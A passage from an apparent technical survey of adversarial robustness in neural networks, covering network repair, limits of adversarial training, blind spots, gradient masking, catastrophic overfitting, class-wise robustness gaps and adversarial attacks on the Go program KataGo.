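The results of You and colleagues do not apply directly to repair with a formal specification. Their repair rate measures how many new mistakes a method corrects after it has seen other mistakes by the same network. REASSURE guarantees correct outputs on the linear pieces that contain the images it was given, so it can keep its guarantee and still have a low repair rate. PRDNN, APRNN, SpecRepair and the tool of Yang and colleagues are on the study's list of 36 known methods, but not among the 16 they tested.

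Inputs that violate one safety rule often lie close together and need similar corrections, while misclassified photographs may have nothing in common. Sotoudeh and Thakur could not measure generalisation on their difficult photographs because the images shared no feature that would make a repair for some likely to work on others.

The ACAS Xu counterexamples all violate the same safety property. Fine-tuning generalised slightly better than PRDNN to unseen counterexamples, leaving 216 uncorrected instead of 290. But it also caused 650 regressions on the 5,466 inputs where PRDNN had caused none. The network had already handled nearly all the points used for the repair correctly, and fine-tuning increased the number of errors on them from 3 to 181. The 5,466 inputs appear to come from the region that the safety property covers, so they do not show how either repair changed the network's advice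 elsewhere.

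## Why a finite set of adversarial examples covers little of the input space

Huang and colleagues warned in their 2018 survey that training on adversarial examples may bias a network towards the regions where an attack found them, but they did not describe a mechanism. One possible mechanism is that the added examples give those regions more weight in training, possibly at the expense of the rest. Another is that the examples make the network robust only in their immediate surroundings, however many an engineer adds.

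### How added examples shift the loss

Suppose half of 1,000 training points lie in region A and half in region B. An attack finds 500 adversarial examples, all in A, and an engineer adds them to the data. If every point has the same loss, A's share of the total loss rises from 50% to 67%. At first the shift is usually larger, because the network already fits the original points and fails on the new ones. With a loss of 0.1 on each original point and 2 on each adversarial example, 95% of the total loss comes from A.

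Whether the error in B rises depends on how well the network can fit both regions at once. In the extreme case, a model gives the same output everywhere, although the right answer is 1 in A and 0 in B. Its squared error is lowest when that output equals A's share of the points. As that share rises from 0.5 to 0.67, the error falls from 0.25 to 0.11 in A and rises from 0.25 to 0.44 in B. If future inputs still come equally from both regions, the model has become worse on average. If a network is flexible enough to learn both answers, the weighting hardly matters.

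This may have happened to the household robot networks of Zavatteri and colleagues. In the longest run, the added examples eventually far outnumbered the original data, and the error on the original task more than doubled. An engineer can restore the balance by halving the weight of every point in A, but then each correction also counts half as much. Standard adversarial training keeps the number of points in each region unchanged because it replaces every training image with one attacked version, although regions where attacks succeed still contribute more of the loss.

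### How much of a box one example secures

Local robustness must hold throughout the box around an image. A handwritten digit from the MNIST collection has 784 pixels, so its box is a cube in 784 dimensions. Suppose that training on one adversarial example makes the network correct on a smaller cube around it, with half the radius. The smaller cube is half as wide in each direction, so its share of the full cube is

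$$2^{-784} \approx 10^{-236}.$$

A billion such examples would cover at most $10^{-227}$ of the cube. For an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs, one example would cover 1/32 of the box, and 32 well-placed examples would cover all of it.

The calculation proves less than it seems to, partly because volume is a misleading measure in so many dimensions. A cube with 99% of the radius fills only 0.04% of the full cube's volume, yet a network robust to every change up to 99% of the limit would be almost as good as one that met the specification.

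Networks also generalise between points. A linear classifier with two classes comes closest to a mistake at one corner of the cube, so if it classifies that corner correctly, it classifies the entire cube correctly, whatever the number of dimensions. Retraining moves the worst corner only if it changes the sign of a weight.

In the repair experiments of Chi and colleagues, PRDNN's corrections carried over to most of the other adversarial examples in the same boxes, far more than the volume calculation would suggest. But a new attack still succeeded on every image. An attacker needs only one remaining counterexample in each box, so a network can classify nearly all of the volume correctly and still have no robustness.

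### Balls around the training images

A network also has to be robust around images outside its training set. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) calculate how many training images this takes if training makes the network robust only within a ball around each one.

They assume that the images of each class form a smooth surface, or manifold, of fairly low dimension $k$ within the space of all possible pixel values. Handwritten digits, for example, differ in slant, thickness and a few other ways, so $k$ should be far below 784, the number of pixels in each image. A robust classifier must be right throughout a tube around the surface, which contains every point within a distance $\epsilon$ of it. Their model of adversarial training guarantees the right label within a distance $r$ of each training point, where $r$ is half the gap between the classes,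 but allows any label elsewhere. They compare it with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point.

Suppose that two classes lie on parallel lines a distance of 2 apart, so that $r = 1$, and that the classifier must be robust to changes of up to $\epsilon = 0.8$. The hardest input to classify correctly lies midway between two neighbouring training points and 0.8 off the line, towards the other class. A ball of radius 1 around a training point contains this input only if the point is at most 0.6 away along the line, since $0.6^2 + 0.8^2 = 1$. The nearest-neighbour classifier only needs a training point of the right class to be closer than any of the other class. Points of the other class are at least 1.2 away, so the nearest training point of the right class can be up to 0.89 away along the line.

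The method that secures only balls therefore needs about 1.5 times as many points on a line. The difference compounds with each dimension of the surface. On two parallel flat sheets with $k$ dimensions, the ratio between the two training sets is

$$\left(\frac{4}{1+\epsilon}\right)^{k/2} \ge 2^{k/2},$$

which is about 2,900 for $k = 20$ and $\epsilon = 0.8$.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also calculate how much of the tube the balls cover. If the number of training points and $k$ stay the same while the number of pixels grows, the covered share tends to zero. For a flat two-dimensional sheet, with training points on a grid just dense enough for the balls to cover the sheet, their formula gives an upper bound of $\pi/d$ on this share, where $d$ is the number of pixels. With 784 pixels, the balls cover the entire sheet but at most 0.4% of a tube with the same radius as the balls. In this model,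 accuracy on natural images requires far fewer training images than robustness around them.

Real networks do not behave arbitrarily away from their training data, so Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also tested trained networks. They placed two classes on parallel squares with sides of length 20, again a distance of 2 apart, in spaces of increasing dimension. Balls of radius 1 around a grid of 450 training points covered both squares. Even after the networks were trained against attacks of up to that radius, new attacks succeeded with smaller changes, and the changes needed shrank as dimensions were added. Training on 1,682 or 6,498 points helped, but the networks were still less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450 points, which made no mistakes.

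Nearest neighbours is still not a good classifier for photographs, because distance between pixel values is a poor guide to what a picture shows. Even on MNIST, an attack designed for the nearest-neighbour classifier fooled it. A follow-up, *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019), keeps the neural network but has the attack used in training search the region of inputs closer to one training image than to any other, instead of a ball of fixed size. The paper reports the best robustness on MNIST at the time and competitive results on CIFAR-10.

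### Blind spots away from the training data

If adversarial training mainly protects inputs near the training images, test images farther away should be easier to attack. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, using adversarially trained classifiers for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. For each test image, they measured the average distance to the five nearest training images, using a network's internal features instead of raw pixels. They then attacked every image the classifier had labelled correctly.

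On all three datasets, attacks tended to succeed more often on images further from the training data. The trend was the same whether the features came from an ordinary network or an adversarially trained one. This correlation alone does not show that distance causes the weakness, since unusual images may be harder to classify for other reasons.

Zhang and colleagues therefore altered the test images themselves. With pixel values between −0.5 and 0.5, they replaced each value $x$ by $\alpha x + \beta$, which changes the contrast and brightness. Some choices of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ turn the black background of a digit grey and leave its brightest strokes white. To allow for the lower contrast, they also reduced the largest change that the attack could make to a pixel:

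| Background of the digits | Largest change per pixel | Accuracy without attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (original) | 0.30 | 98.2% | 9.7% |
| 10% grey | 0.27 | 98.5% | 82.5% |
| 20% grey | 0.24 | 98.5% | 95.5% |
| 30% grey | 0.21 | 98.1% | 99.95% |

The network still recognised the altered digits as well as before, but it had lost most of its robustness. On Fashion-MNIST, the same 10% shift raised attack success from 6.4% to 56%, again with no loss of accuracy. Checking only accuracy on the new images would therefore not reveal the loss of robustness.

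Distance from the training data does not fully explain this result. In another test, Zhang and colleagues reduced the contrast to 70% by moving every pixel towards mid-grey, which turned the black background 15% grey and dimmed the white strokes. Attack success rose to 82%, even though the altered images were hardly further from the training images than the originals, at least by the measure that had predicted which test images were vulnerable.

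The network may instead have learned a shortcut that works only for MNIST. MNIST digits are almost entirely black and white, so a network can resist changes of 0.3 by treating every pixel below a threshold slightly above 0.3 as black. If the background is already at 0.1, a change of 0.27 raises it to 0.37, which may exceed the threshold. The training images all had black backgrounds, so training on adversarial examples generated from them would not have penalised the shortcut for failing on images with grey backgrounds.

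Training on images with varied contrast might remove this weakness. Zhang and colleagues accept that data augmentation can eliminate some blind spots, but argue that nobody can list all the variations that matter for complex images. They found similar blind spots in networks produced by certified training, which also optimises its guarantees only around the training images.

### The same task with different pixel values

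Retraining on altered images does not always restore the original robustness. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) altered entire datasets, then trained and tested new networks on them. In one experiment, they saturated CIFAR-10 photographs by pushing each pixel value towards 0 or 1. The pictures remained recognisable, and ordinary training reached almost the same accuracy on them as on the originals. But with adversarial training, saturation raised the share of test images still classified correctly under attack from 43.2% to 79.7%, and lowered accuracy without an attack from 85.4% to 80.0%.

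Blurring the edges of MNIST digits made networks less robust. Changing the brightness of CIFAR-10 images also changed the networks' robustness considerably. Reducing Fashion-MNIST pictures to outlines lowered the accuracy of ordinary networks from 92.7% to 88.3% but raised robust accuracy from 65.3% to 86.6%.

A simplified version of one of their theoretical examples shows why two tasks can differ so much. Suppose images have 3,072 pixels with random values between 0 and 1, and an attack may change each pixel by up to 8/255. In one task, the class depends only on whether the first pixel is above 0.5. An attack then succeeds only if that pixel is within 8/255 of 0.5, which is true of about 6% of images. In the other task, the class depends on whether the sum of all the pixels is above 1,536. Changing every pixel by 8/255 can shift the sum by about 96, and the sum's standard deviation across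 images is only 16, so an attack succeeds on nearly every image. A classifier can be perfectly accurate on both tasks. More training examples would not make it more robust on the second task, because the boundary between the classes is already in the right place.

Ding and colleagues also tested whether volume explained the large differences in robustness. A pixel already at 0 or 1 can change in only one direction, so saturated pixels reduce the volume of valid changes around an image by a factor of about $2^{2990}$. They removed this difference in volume by letting the attack use values below 0 and above 1. The large differences in robustness remained, so volume did not account for them.

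Greater distances between the classes did not fully explain the results either. Ding and colleagues reduced the contrast of the original MNIST digits, and of a purely black-and-white version, until the classes were as close together as in the blurred versions. Networks trained on these sharper digits were still more robust than those trained on the blurred ones. Adding training images improved robust accuracy on the MNIST variants only up to 27,000 images, but on CIFAR-10 robust accuracy was still rising when they used the whole training set.

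### Fresh examples and far more data

The calculations for a stored set of examples do not apply directly to modern adversarial training, which generates new adversarial examples against the current network at every step. The network therefore trains on a huge number of different examples, each aimed at a weakness it had at the time. In tests by Chi and colleagues, TRADES, which works this way, protected most digit images from a new attack, while repairs based on stored examples protected almost none. The methods also differ in other ways.

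Fresh attacks still start from a finite set of images, which can lead to robust overfitting, where the training loss keeps falling while robustness on test images gets worse. The most effective remedy so far has been to train on many more images, which a generative model can create. The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images, and recent methods add millions of synthetic ones. The first four rows below come from *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026), and the last comes from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still labels correctly under AutoAttack, with changes of up to 8/255.

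| Synthetic images added | Network | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.6% | 55.3% |
| 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 91.1% | 63.4% |
| 20 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| 50 million | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 300 million | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

Some of the improvement comes from larger networks and longer training. Only the rows for 1 million and 20 million images use the same network, and the run with 20 million was also six times as long. But doubling the length of the run with 1 million images raised robust accuracy by only 0.6 points, so the additional data probably account for much of the 4-point difference.

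The network in the last row was still first on RobustBench in April 2026. The leaderboard lists a robust accuracy of 44.0% for the original network of Madry and colleagues and 0% for an ordinary network. Adversarial training has become much more effective since Zhang and colleagues argued that it could not scale to complex images, but more than a quarter of CIFAR-10 test images remain vulnerable. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best robust accuracy is only 42.7%. These figures are averages over all classes for one type of attack, so they can hide large differences between classes and between attacks.

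Results from a fixed set of attacks can also overstate robustness. A modified version of the leading network scored 75.3% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the modification reduced this to 73.1%.

Ordinary images seem to help much less when models aren't adversarially trained on them. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. On average, ten times as much data reduced attack success by 3.2%, while a model ten times as large reduced it by 13.4%. The attacks included random noise, masks and style changes, and did not use the network's gradients to find the worst possible change, so these figures are not comparable with RobustBench's.

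Robust networks also tend to be less accurate on unaltered images, which is relevant to Huang and colleagues' concern about damage elsewhere. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary networks. Where figures for the same architecture were available, models made robust to changes of up to 8/255 were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 points less accurate on CIFAR-100. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models averaged 93.7% accuracy, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the adversarial examples, because the models also differ in their training data and other details.

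Adding more data has diminishing returns. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, who trained the leading network, fitted the loss under attack with the formula

$$L = \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images and the other letters are constants. Larger networks and more data shrink the first two terms, but $E$ remains. The constants $B$ and $E$ also depend on the quality of the synthetic images. Even with unlimited, perfect synthetic data, they predict that robust accuracy would level off at about 90%. Approaching that level would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, almost a billion times as many as they used for their best network.

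Some of the remaining 10% comes from images whose original labels are no longer correct. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people images that had fooled their network, and estimated that human accuracy under AutoAttack would also be about 90%. For roughly a tenth of the attacked images, the original label no longer matched what people saw. More training data cannot correct these cases, because the specification requires the wrong answer.

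## How the attack and the class decide where robustness is gained

Two attacks with the same limit on how far they may change an image can return quite different counterexamples. Each attack finds some failures more easily than others, and a network trained on the easily found ones may improve little on the rest. This unevenness can appear around the training images, unlike the blind spots, which lie away from the training data. Robustness also differs greatly between classes, even when the training set has the same number of images in each.

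### Robust to one search method

Early studies usually measured robustness with the same attack that had produced the training examples. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) instead tested a small digit classifier with two search methods. The existing method, L-BFGS, looks for a small change to the image that raises the network's loss. The paper's new method searches only the region around the image where the network is linear, using a linear program to find the closest point that receives the network's second-choice label for the image.

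They fine-tuned the classifier for two rounds on examples from one method, then measured the result with both. The table gives the share of test images for which each method found an adversarial example within 20 brightness steps out of 255:

| Fine-tuned on examples from | Found by L-BFGS | Found by linear programs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (original network) | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| L-BFGS | 0.99% | 6.97% |
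| Linear programs | 1.12% | 5.03% |

Fine-tuning on examples from L-BFGS removed a quarter of the failures as measured with L-BFGS, but only 2.5% as measured with the linear programs. Fine-tuning on examples from the linear programs lowered the failure rate on both measures, so the method that found more failures also produced more useful training data. After this fine-tuning, the failure rate measured with the linear programs was 5.03%. This is a lower bound, because the linear programs search only one linear piece of the network and consider only one wrong label per image.

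The size of the changes also affects robustness. *DeepFool* (2015) presents an attack that looks for the smallest change that makes a network misclassify an input. The paper reports that fine-tuning on the attack's examples made networks more robust, but fine-tuning on exaggerated versions made them less robust, perhaps because a large change can turn one digit into another.

Repairs that leave the weights alone show similar preferences. The tool in *DeepProv* adjusts the values of selected neurons while the network runs, and chooses the adjustments by comparing ordinary images with the results of one attack. On a digit classifier, the choice of attack made a large difference to accuracy under other attacks:

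| Attack used for the repair | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9% | 3.5% | 38.4% |
| FGSM | 73.1% | 73.8% | 40.5% |
| SPSA | 71.2% | 72.5% | 27.6% |
| Square | 9.0% | 5.9% | 58.3% |

FGSM is a one-step version of PGD, so it makes sense that a repair against one also works against the other. SPSA estimates gradients from the network's outputs, while Square tries random changes without using gradients. Repairing the network against SPSA made it more vulnerable to Square.

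### Label leaking and masked gradients

The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, computes the gradient of the loss once and changes every pixel by the full amount in the direction that should increase the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x \ell(\mathrm{net}_\theta(x), c)\bigr).$$

FGSM takes much less computation than PGD, which needs a new gradient for every step. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, used one-step attacks to train ImageNet classifiers. The accuracy of one network trained on FGSM examples rose from 76.6% on ordinary test images to 88.7% when FGSM changed each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255.

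They called this "label leaking". FGSM uses the correct label to compute how it changes an image, so the change can reveal the label. For example, a classifier might add up weighted pixel values and answer "dog" if the total is positive and "cat" if it is negative. FGSM then darkens the pixels with positive weights in every dog picture and brightens the same pixels in every cat picture. A network can learn to recognise these two patterns without becoming any better at recognising animals.

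The effect disappeared when Kurakin and colleagues used a one-step attack that does not need the correct label, because it pushes the image towards the class the network considers least likely. But *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports leaking even without the correct labels, so the attack's use of the correct label may not fully explain the effect.

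Removing the leak did not make the network robust to attacks that take many small steps. After training with the one-step least-likely-class attack, a network correctly labelled 74.5% of images altered by that attack, compared with 27.2% for an ordinary network. When the attack took many small steps, the trained network's accuracy was 3.0% and the ordinary network's was 1.8%.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways a network can achieve a low loss on one-step adversarial examples. It can resist every change within the limit, or it can make the gradient at each training image a poor guide to where the loss is high, which is called gradient masking. Suppose that brightening a pixel by 8 levels raises the loss from 0.2 to 3, while darkening it by 8 levels lowers the loss to 0.1. If a small kink in the loss makes the gradient at the original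 value point towards darkening, the one-step attack FGSM darkens the pixel and training records a loss of only 0.1. An attack that starts two levels brighter, beyond the kink, follows the overall slope and reaches a loss of 3.

One of the ImageNet networks from the earlier study showed signs of gradient masking. On an ordinary network, the one-step attack achieved 19% of the loss that a many-step attack could reach, but on the adversarially trained network it achieved only 7%. A direct one-step attack on the trained network caused an error rate of 26.6%, while images computed on an ordinary network of a different design caused 36.3%. An attacker who knows the network's weights should do at least as well as one who does not, so this result suggests that the gradients are misleading.

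Ensemble adversarial training adds examples computed on other, fixed networks, so the network being trained cannot weaken them by distorting its own gradients. The method greatly improved robustness to attacks computed on other networks, and a model trained this way won the first round of a 2017 competition on defences. Robustness to such attacks is a weaker guarantee than robustness to an attacker who has the network's weights.

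### Catastrophic overfitting

Gradient masking can appear suddenly. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with FGSM became steadily more robust until about the thirteenth pass through the data. Its accuracy then collapsed under PGD but jumped under FGSM. The same happened with a one-step version of DeepFool.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named this failure "catastrophic overfitting" and found that a small change to FGSM can prevent it. Instead of starting at the original image, the attack starts at a random point in the box around it. They trained the same CIFAR-10 network with different starting points and step sizes, and tested it with 50-step PGD and changes of up to 8/255:

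| Attack used in training | Step size | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the image | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| The same, stopped early | 8/255 | 71.1% | 38.9% |
| FGSM from a random point | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| FGSM from a random point | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| FGSM from a random point | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Seven-step PGD | – | 82.5% | 50.7% |

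Wong and colleagues suggest that the failing versions produce too little variety in their pixel changes. Without a random start, FGSM changes each pixel by exactly $-\epsilon$, 0 or $+\epsilon$, so the network never trains on values in between. A random start with a step of $2\epsilon$ has the same problem, because every pixel with a non-zero gradient overshoots the limit and is clipped to exactly $\pm\epsilon$. With a step of $1.25\epsilon$, about 37% of pixels end up strictly inside the limits. When they attacked a collapsed network with PGD, the successful changes did tend to have these in-between values.

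Accuracy without an attack does not reveal the collapse, since the two collapsed networks scored at least as well as the others. Running a five-step PGD attack on a small batch of training images after each pass is enough to detect it. An engineer can then keep the last network from before the collapse, although the table shows that stopping early greatly lowers accuracy without an attack.

Wong and colleagues also ran an exact verifier on small digit classifiers, to check that random starts had not just made counterexamples harder for PGD to find. For pixel changes of up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the verifier proved robustness on 96.8% of images after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training. The CIFAR-10 networks were too large to verify.

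*Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) describes other, later methods for preventing the collapse: adding stronger random noise without moving the result back into the box, starting from changes found in earlier passes, or penalising differences between the gradients at the original and altered images. It argues that these methods do not adequately explain the mechanism behind the collapse. Catastrophic overfitting remains a research problem in 2026, and *SORA* (2026) uses plain FGSM training as a baseline for how well other methods avoid it.

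### Robustness to different kinds of change

PGD training usually limits how much each pixel can change, which is a limit on the $L_\infty$ norm. An attacker could instead change a few pixels a lot, or rotate the picture. A limit on the $L_1$ norm restricts the total size of all the pixel changes, so it allows a large change to one pixel but not a moderate change to all of them.

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove that for some tasks no classifier can resist both types of perturbation. A simplified version of their example has two classes, +1 and −1. One strong feature always equals the class. There are also 10,000 weak features, each of which averages 0.02 in class +1 and −0.02 in class −1, with a standard deviation of 1. The sum of the weak features alone predicts the class with 97.7% accuracy.

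An $L_\infty$ attack with a limit of 0.04 can shift all the weak features so that together they look exactly like the other class, but it barely affects the strong feature. An $L_1$ attack with a limit of 2 can reverse the strong feature but has almost no effect on the sum of the weak ones. Suppose the strong feature indicates +1 and the weak features indicate −1. The input could be from class +1 after an $L_\infty$ attack or from class −1 after an $L_1$ attack, and a classifier has to give the same answer in both cases. Its error averaged over the two attacks is therefore at least 50%, no better than always choosing the same class.

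The trade-off is less extreme on real images. On CIFAR-10, a network trained against $L_\infty$ changes of up to 4/255 was correct on 71.0% of images under that attack, but on only 16.4% when the attacker could choose either $L_\infty$ or $L_1$ for each image. Training on the worse of the two attacks for each image raised the 16.4% to 61.1%. Without a trade-off, a single network could have reached 66.2%, the accuracy of a network trained and tested only on $L_1$. Training methods have improved since 2019, so the gap between 61.1% and 66.2% is more informative than the absolute figures.

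Training against two kinds of attack does not make a network equally robust to combinations of them. Another CIFAR-10 network, trained against $L_\infty$ changes and small rotations and shifts, was correct on 65.7% of images when the attacker had to choose one kind. Its accuracy fell to 56.0% when the attacker could combine smaller changes of both kinds. Combining attacks in two norms lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

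Gradient masking made the results on handwritten digits much worse. A network trained against $L_\infty$, $L_1$ and $L_2$ attacks ($L_2$ is the ordinary straight-line distance) was correct on only about half the images when attacks without gradients were included. Its first layer had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, the same shortcut that may explain the failures on digits with grey backgrounds. The $L_1$ and $L_2$ attacks can push a few black pixels past the threshold, but the gradient is zero below it, so it gives a gradient attack no information about which pixels to change. The training loss was therefore low because the attacks had failed to find the counterexamples. PGD training can cause gradient masking too, although it avoids the simpler failures of FGSM.

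Each additional kind of attack also slows training, since the method has to generate examples of every kind. Tramèr and Boneh noticed that their networks usually resisted either all the attacks on an image or none of them, which suggests that some images are easier to make robust regardless of the attack.

### Cats and cars

Adversarial training also makes some classes more robust than others. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with PGD and evaluated each class separately. The training set contains 5,000 images of each class, so unequal class sizes do not explain the differences.

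| Class | Error after ordinary training | Error after adversarial training | Accuracy under PGD after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 17.3% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 33.6% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 59.2% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 65.7% |

Without adversarial training, accuracy under PGD was zero in every class. Cats gained the least robustness and lost the most accuracy. Their error rate rose by 23.5 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for cars, but it roughly tripled for both classes.

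Xu and colleagues prove that adversarial training can widen a gap that already exists. In a one-dimensional version of their example, each input is a single number. An easy class has a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 1, and a hard class has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. The classifier is a boundary between them, and an attack can move each input by up to 1. Ordinary training chooses the boundary with the lowest average error, and adversarial training chooses the one with the lowest average error under attack:

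| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | −0.78 | −0.34 |
| Error without attack, easy class | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Error without attack, hard class | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| Error under attack, easy class | 11.0% | 4.8% |
| Error under attack, hard class | 8.3% | 12.1% |

The attack pushes both classes towards the boundary. The easy class is more tightly packed, so moving the boundary away from it prevents more errors there than it adds in the hard class. The average error under attack falls from 9.6% to 8.5%, but the hard class becomes less accurate and less robust. On CIFAR-10 every class gained some robustness, because none had any after ordinary training.

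### Whether some classes are simply harder

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found differences between classes in ordinary networks too, perhaps because some classes, such as cats, are harder to recognise. Adversarial training tended to increase these differences.

*Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) provides stronger evidence that the data matter. It tested four adversarial training methods against five attacks on CIFAR-10. Automobiles were the most robust class and cats the least in all 20 combinations. With standard PGD training, for example, accuracy under PGD was 71.6% for automobiles and 25.3% for cats. The networks mostly confused similar classes, such as cats and dogs, and rarely mistook an animal for a vehicle. Cats resemble several other classes, so a small change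 to an image of a cat is more likely to move it across a decision boundary.

The measured gap between classes also depends on the attack, and a weak attack can make a network look fairer than it is. Tian and colleagues modified PGD to exploit the weaker classes. Against a network trained with the MART method, the modified attack lowered accuracy on cats from 35.4% to 26.3%, but on automobiles only from 78.0% to 77.1%.

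On ImageNet, much of the unevenness exists before adversarial training. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, measured each class's error on unaltered images. The standard deviation across classes was 15.7 percentage points for an ordinary network and 17.8 after adversarial training, while the average error rose from 20.9% to 32.2%. Under PGD attack, the standard deviation rose much more, from 4.7 to 15.8 points, but only because the ordinary network had failed almost equally badly on every class.

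The difficulty of the classes thus largely explains which ones end up least robust. But the gap in robustness between classes may not be fixed, because in the one-dimensional example it changes with the training objective even though the data stay the same. If the objective also matters in real networks, changing how much each class counts should reduce the gap.

### Reweighting, larger changes and extra labels

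Xu and colleagues tested this by starting from an adversarially trained network and repeatedly measuring each class on held-out images. If a class did much worse than average, they either gave its errors more weight or trained it on larger changes, up to 16/255 instead of 8/255. These are the error rates on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Average, no attack | Worst class, no attack | Average under PGD | Worst class under PGD |
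|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD training | 15.5% | 33.8% | 56.4% | 82.7% |
| More weight | 16.0% | 22.5% | 57.6% | 73.3% |
| Larger changes | 16.9% | 24.9% | 51.9% | 75.5% |
| Both | 17.0% | 26.8% | 52.7% | 69.5% |

Using both methods together raised accuracy under attack in the worst class from 17.3% to 30.5%, while average accuracy without an attack fell by 1.5 percentage points. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the combination reduced the worst-class error under PGD from 73.7% to 64.0% and slightly improved average accuracy. The training objective therefore accounts for part of the gap, but a large part remains on CIFAR-10, where the worst class still fails far more often than average.

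Weighting works less well when it targets robustness alone. When Xu and colleagues gave extra weight to deer images that the network classified correctly but an attack could make it misclassify, fewer deer images were vulnerable, but the network misclassified more of them without any attack. Training on larger changes reduced vulnerability without adding these errors. The larger changes probably also explain why average robustness improved.

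*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) chooses the class weights with distributionally robust optimisation, which trains for an unfavourable mixture of classes instead of an equal one. It also proposes a score that combines average accuracy with robust accuracy in the worst class, because a method can improve either while worsening the other.

Amerehi and Healy changed the labels instead. Their network has extra outputs that indicate how an image has been altered, and each adversarial example has a label that is 97% its original class and 3% the alteration. On ImageNet, this reduced the average error under 40-step PGD from 70.3% to 32.7%. It also reduced the error without an attack from 32.2% to 26.7%, still above the ordinary network's 20.9%. The standard deviation across classes under attack fell only from 15.8 to 15.3 points, so the method reduced the average error much more than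 the unevenness.

The large improvement also needs a stronger test. The evaluation used only one adversarial attack, PGD, and the network had trained on a shorter version of it. The extra label rewards the network for recognising altered images, so it could learn to detect traces of PGD instead of resisting changes in general. Testing with an attack that does not use gradients, or with adversarial examples made against another network, could help distinguish the two.

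## Retraining against adaptive opponents in Go and language models

After retraining a network on the failures one attack found, an engineer can run the same attack again or train a new attacker against the repaired network. Rerunning the old attack tests only whether the network now handles the known failures. Researchers have trained new attackers most thoroughly against programs that play the board game Go.

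### How a weak player beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then explores how the game could continue. It plays better when it searches more positions before each move.

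Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attackers could query its network but did not have its weights. The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing when doing so could still change the result, and trained a second attacker against the patched program.

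The second attacker lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside first, which an amateur can easily see. The patched KataGo lost 95.7% of games when it searched 4,096 positions per move. The original KataGo lost 72% even when it searched ten million positions per move.

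The attacker beats KataGo but loses to most amateurs. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one after receiving a two-stone handicap, as the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). The cyclic attack needs no handicap, and human experts have learned to use it. It also works against several other Go programs.

### Three attempts to remove the weakness

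From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written cyclic positions. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found more examples. The retrained networks defended well against the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested whether the networks could also withstand new attackers.

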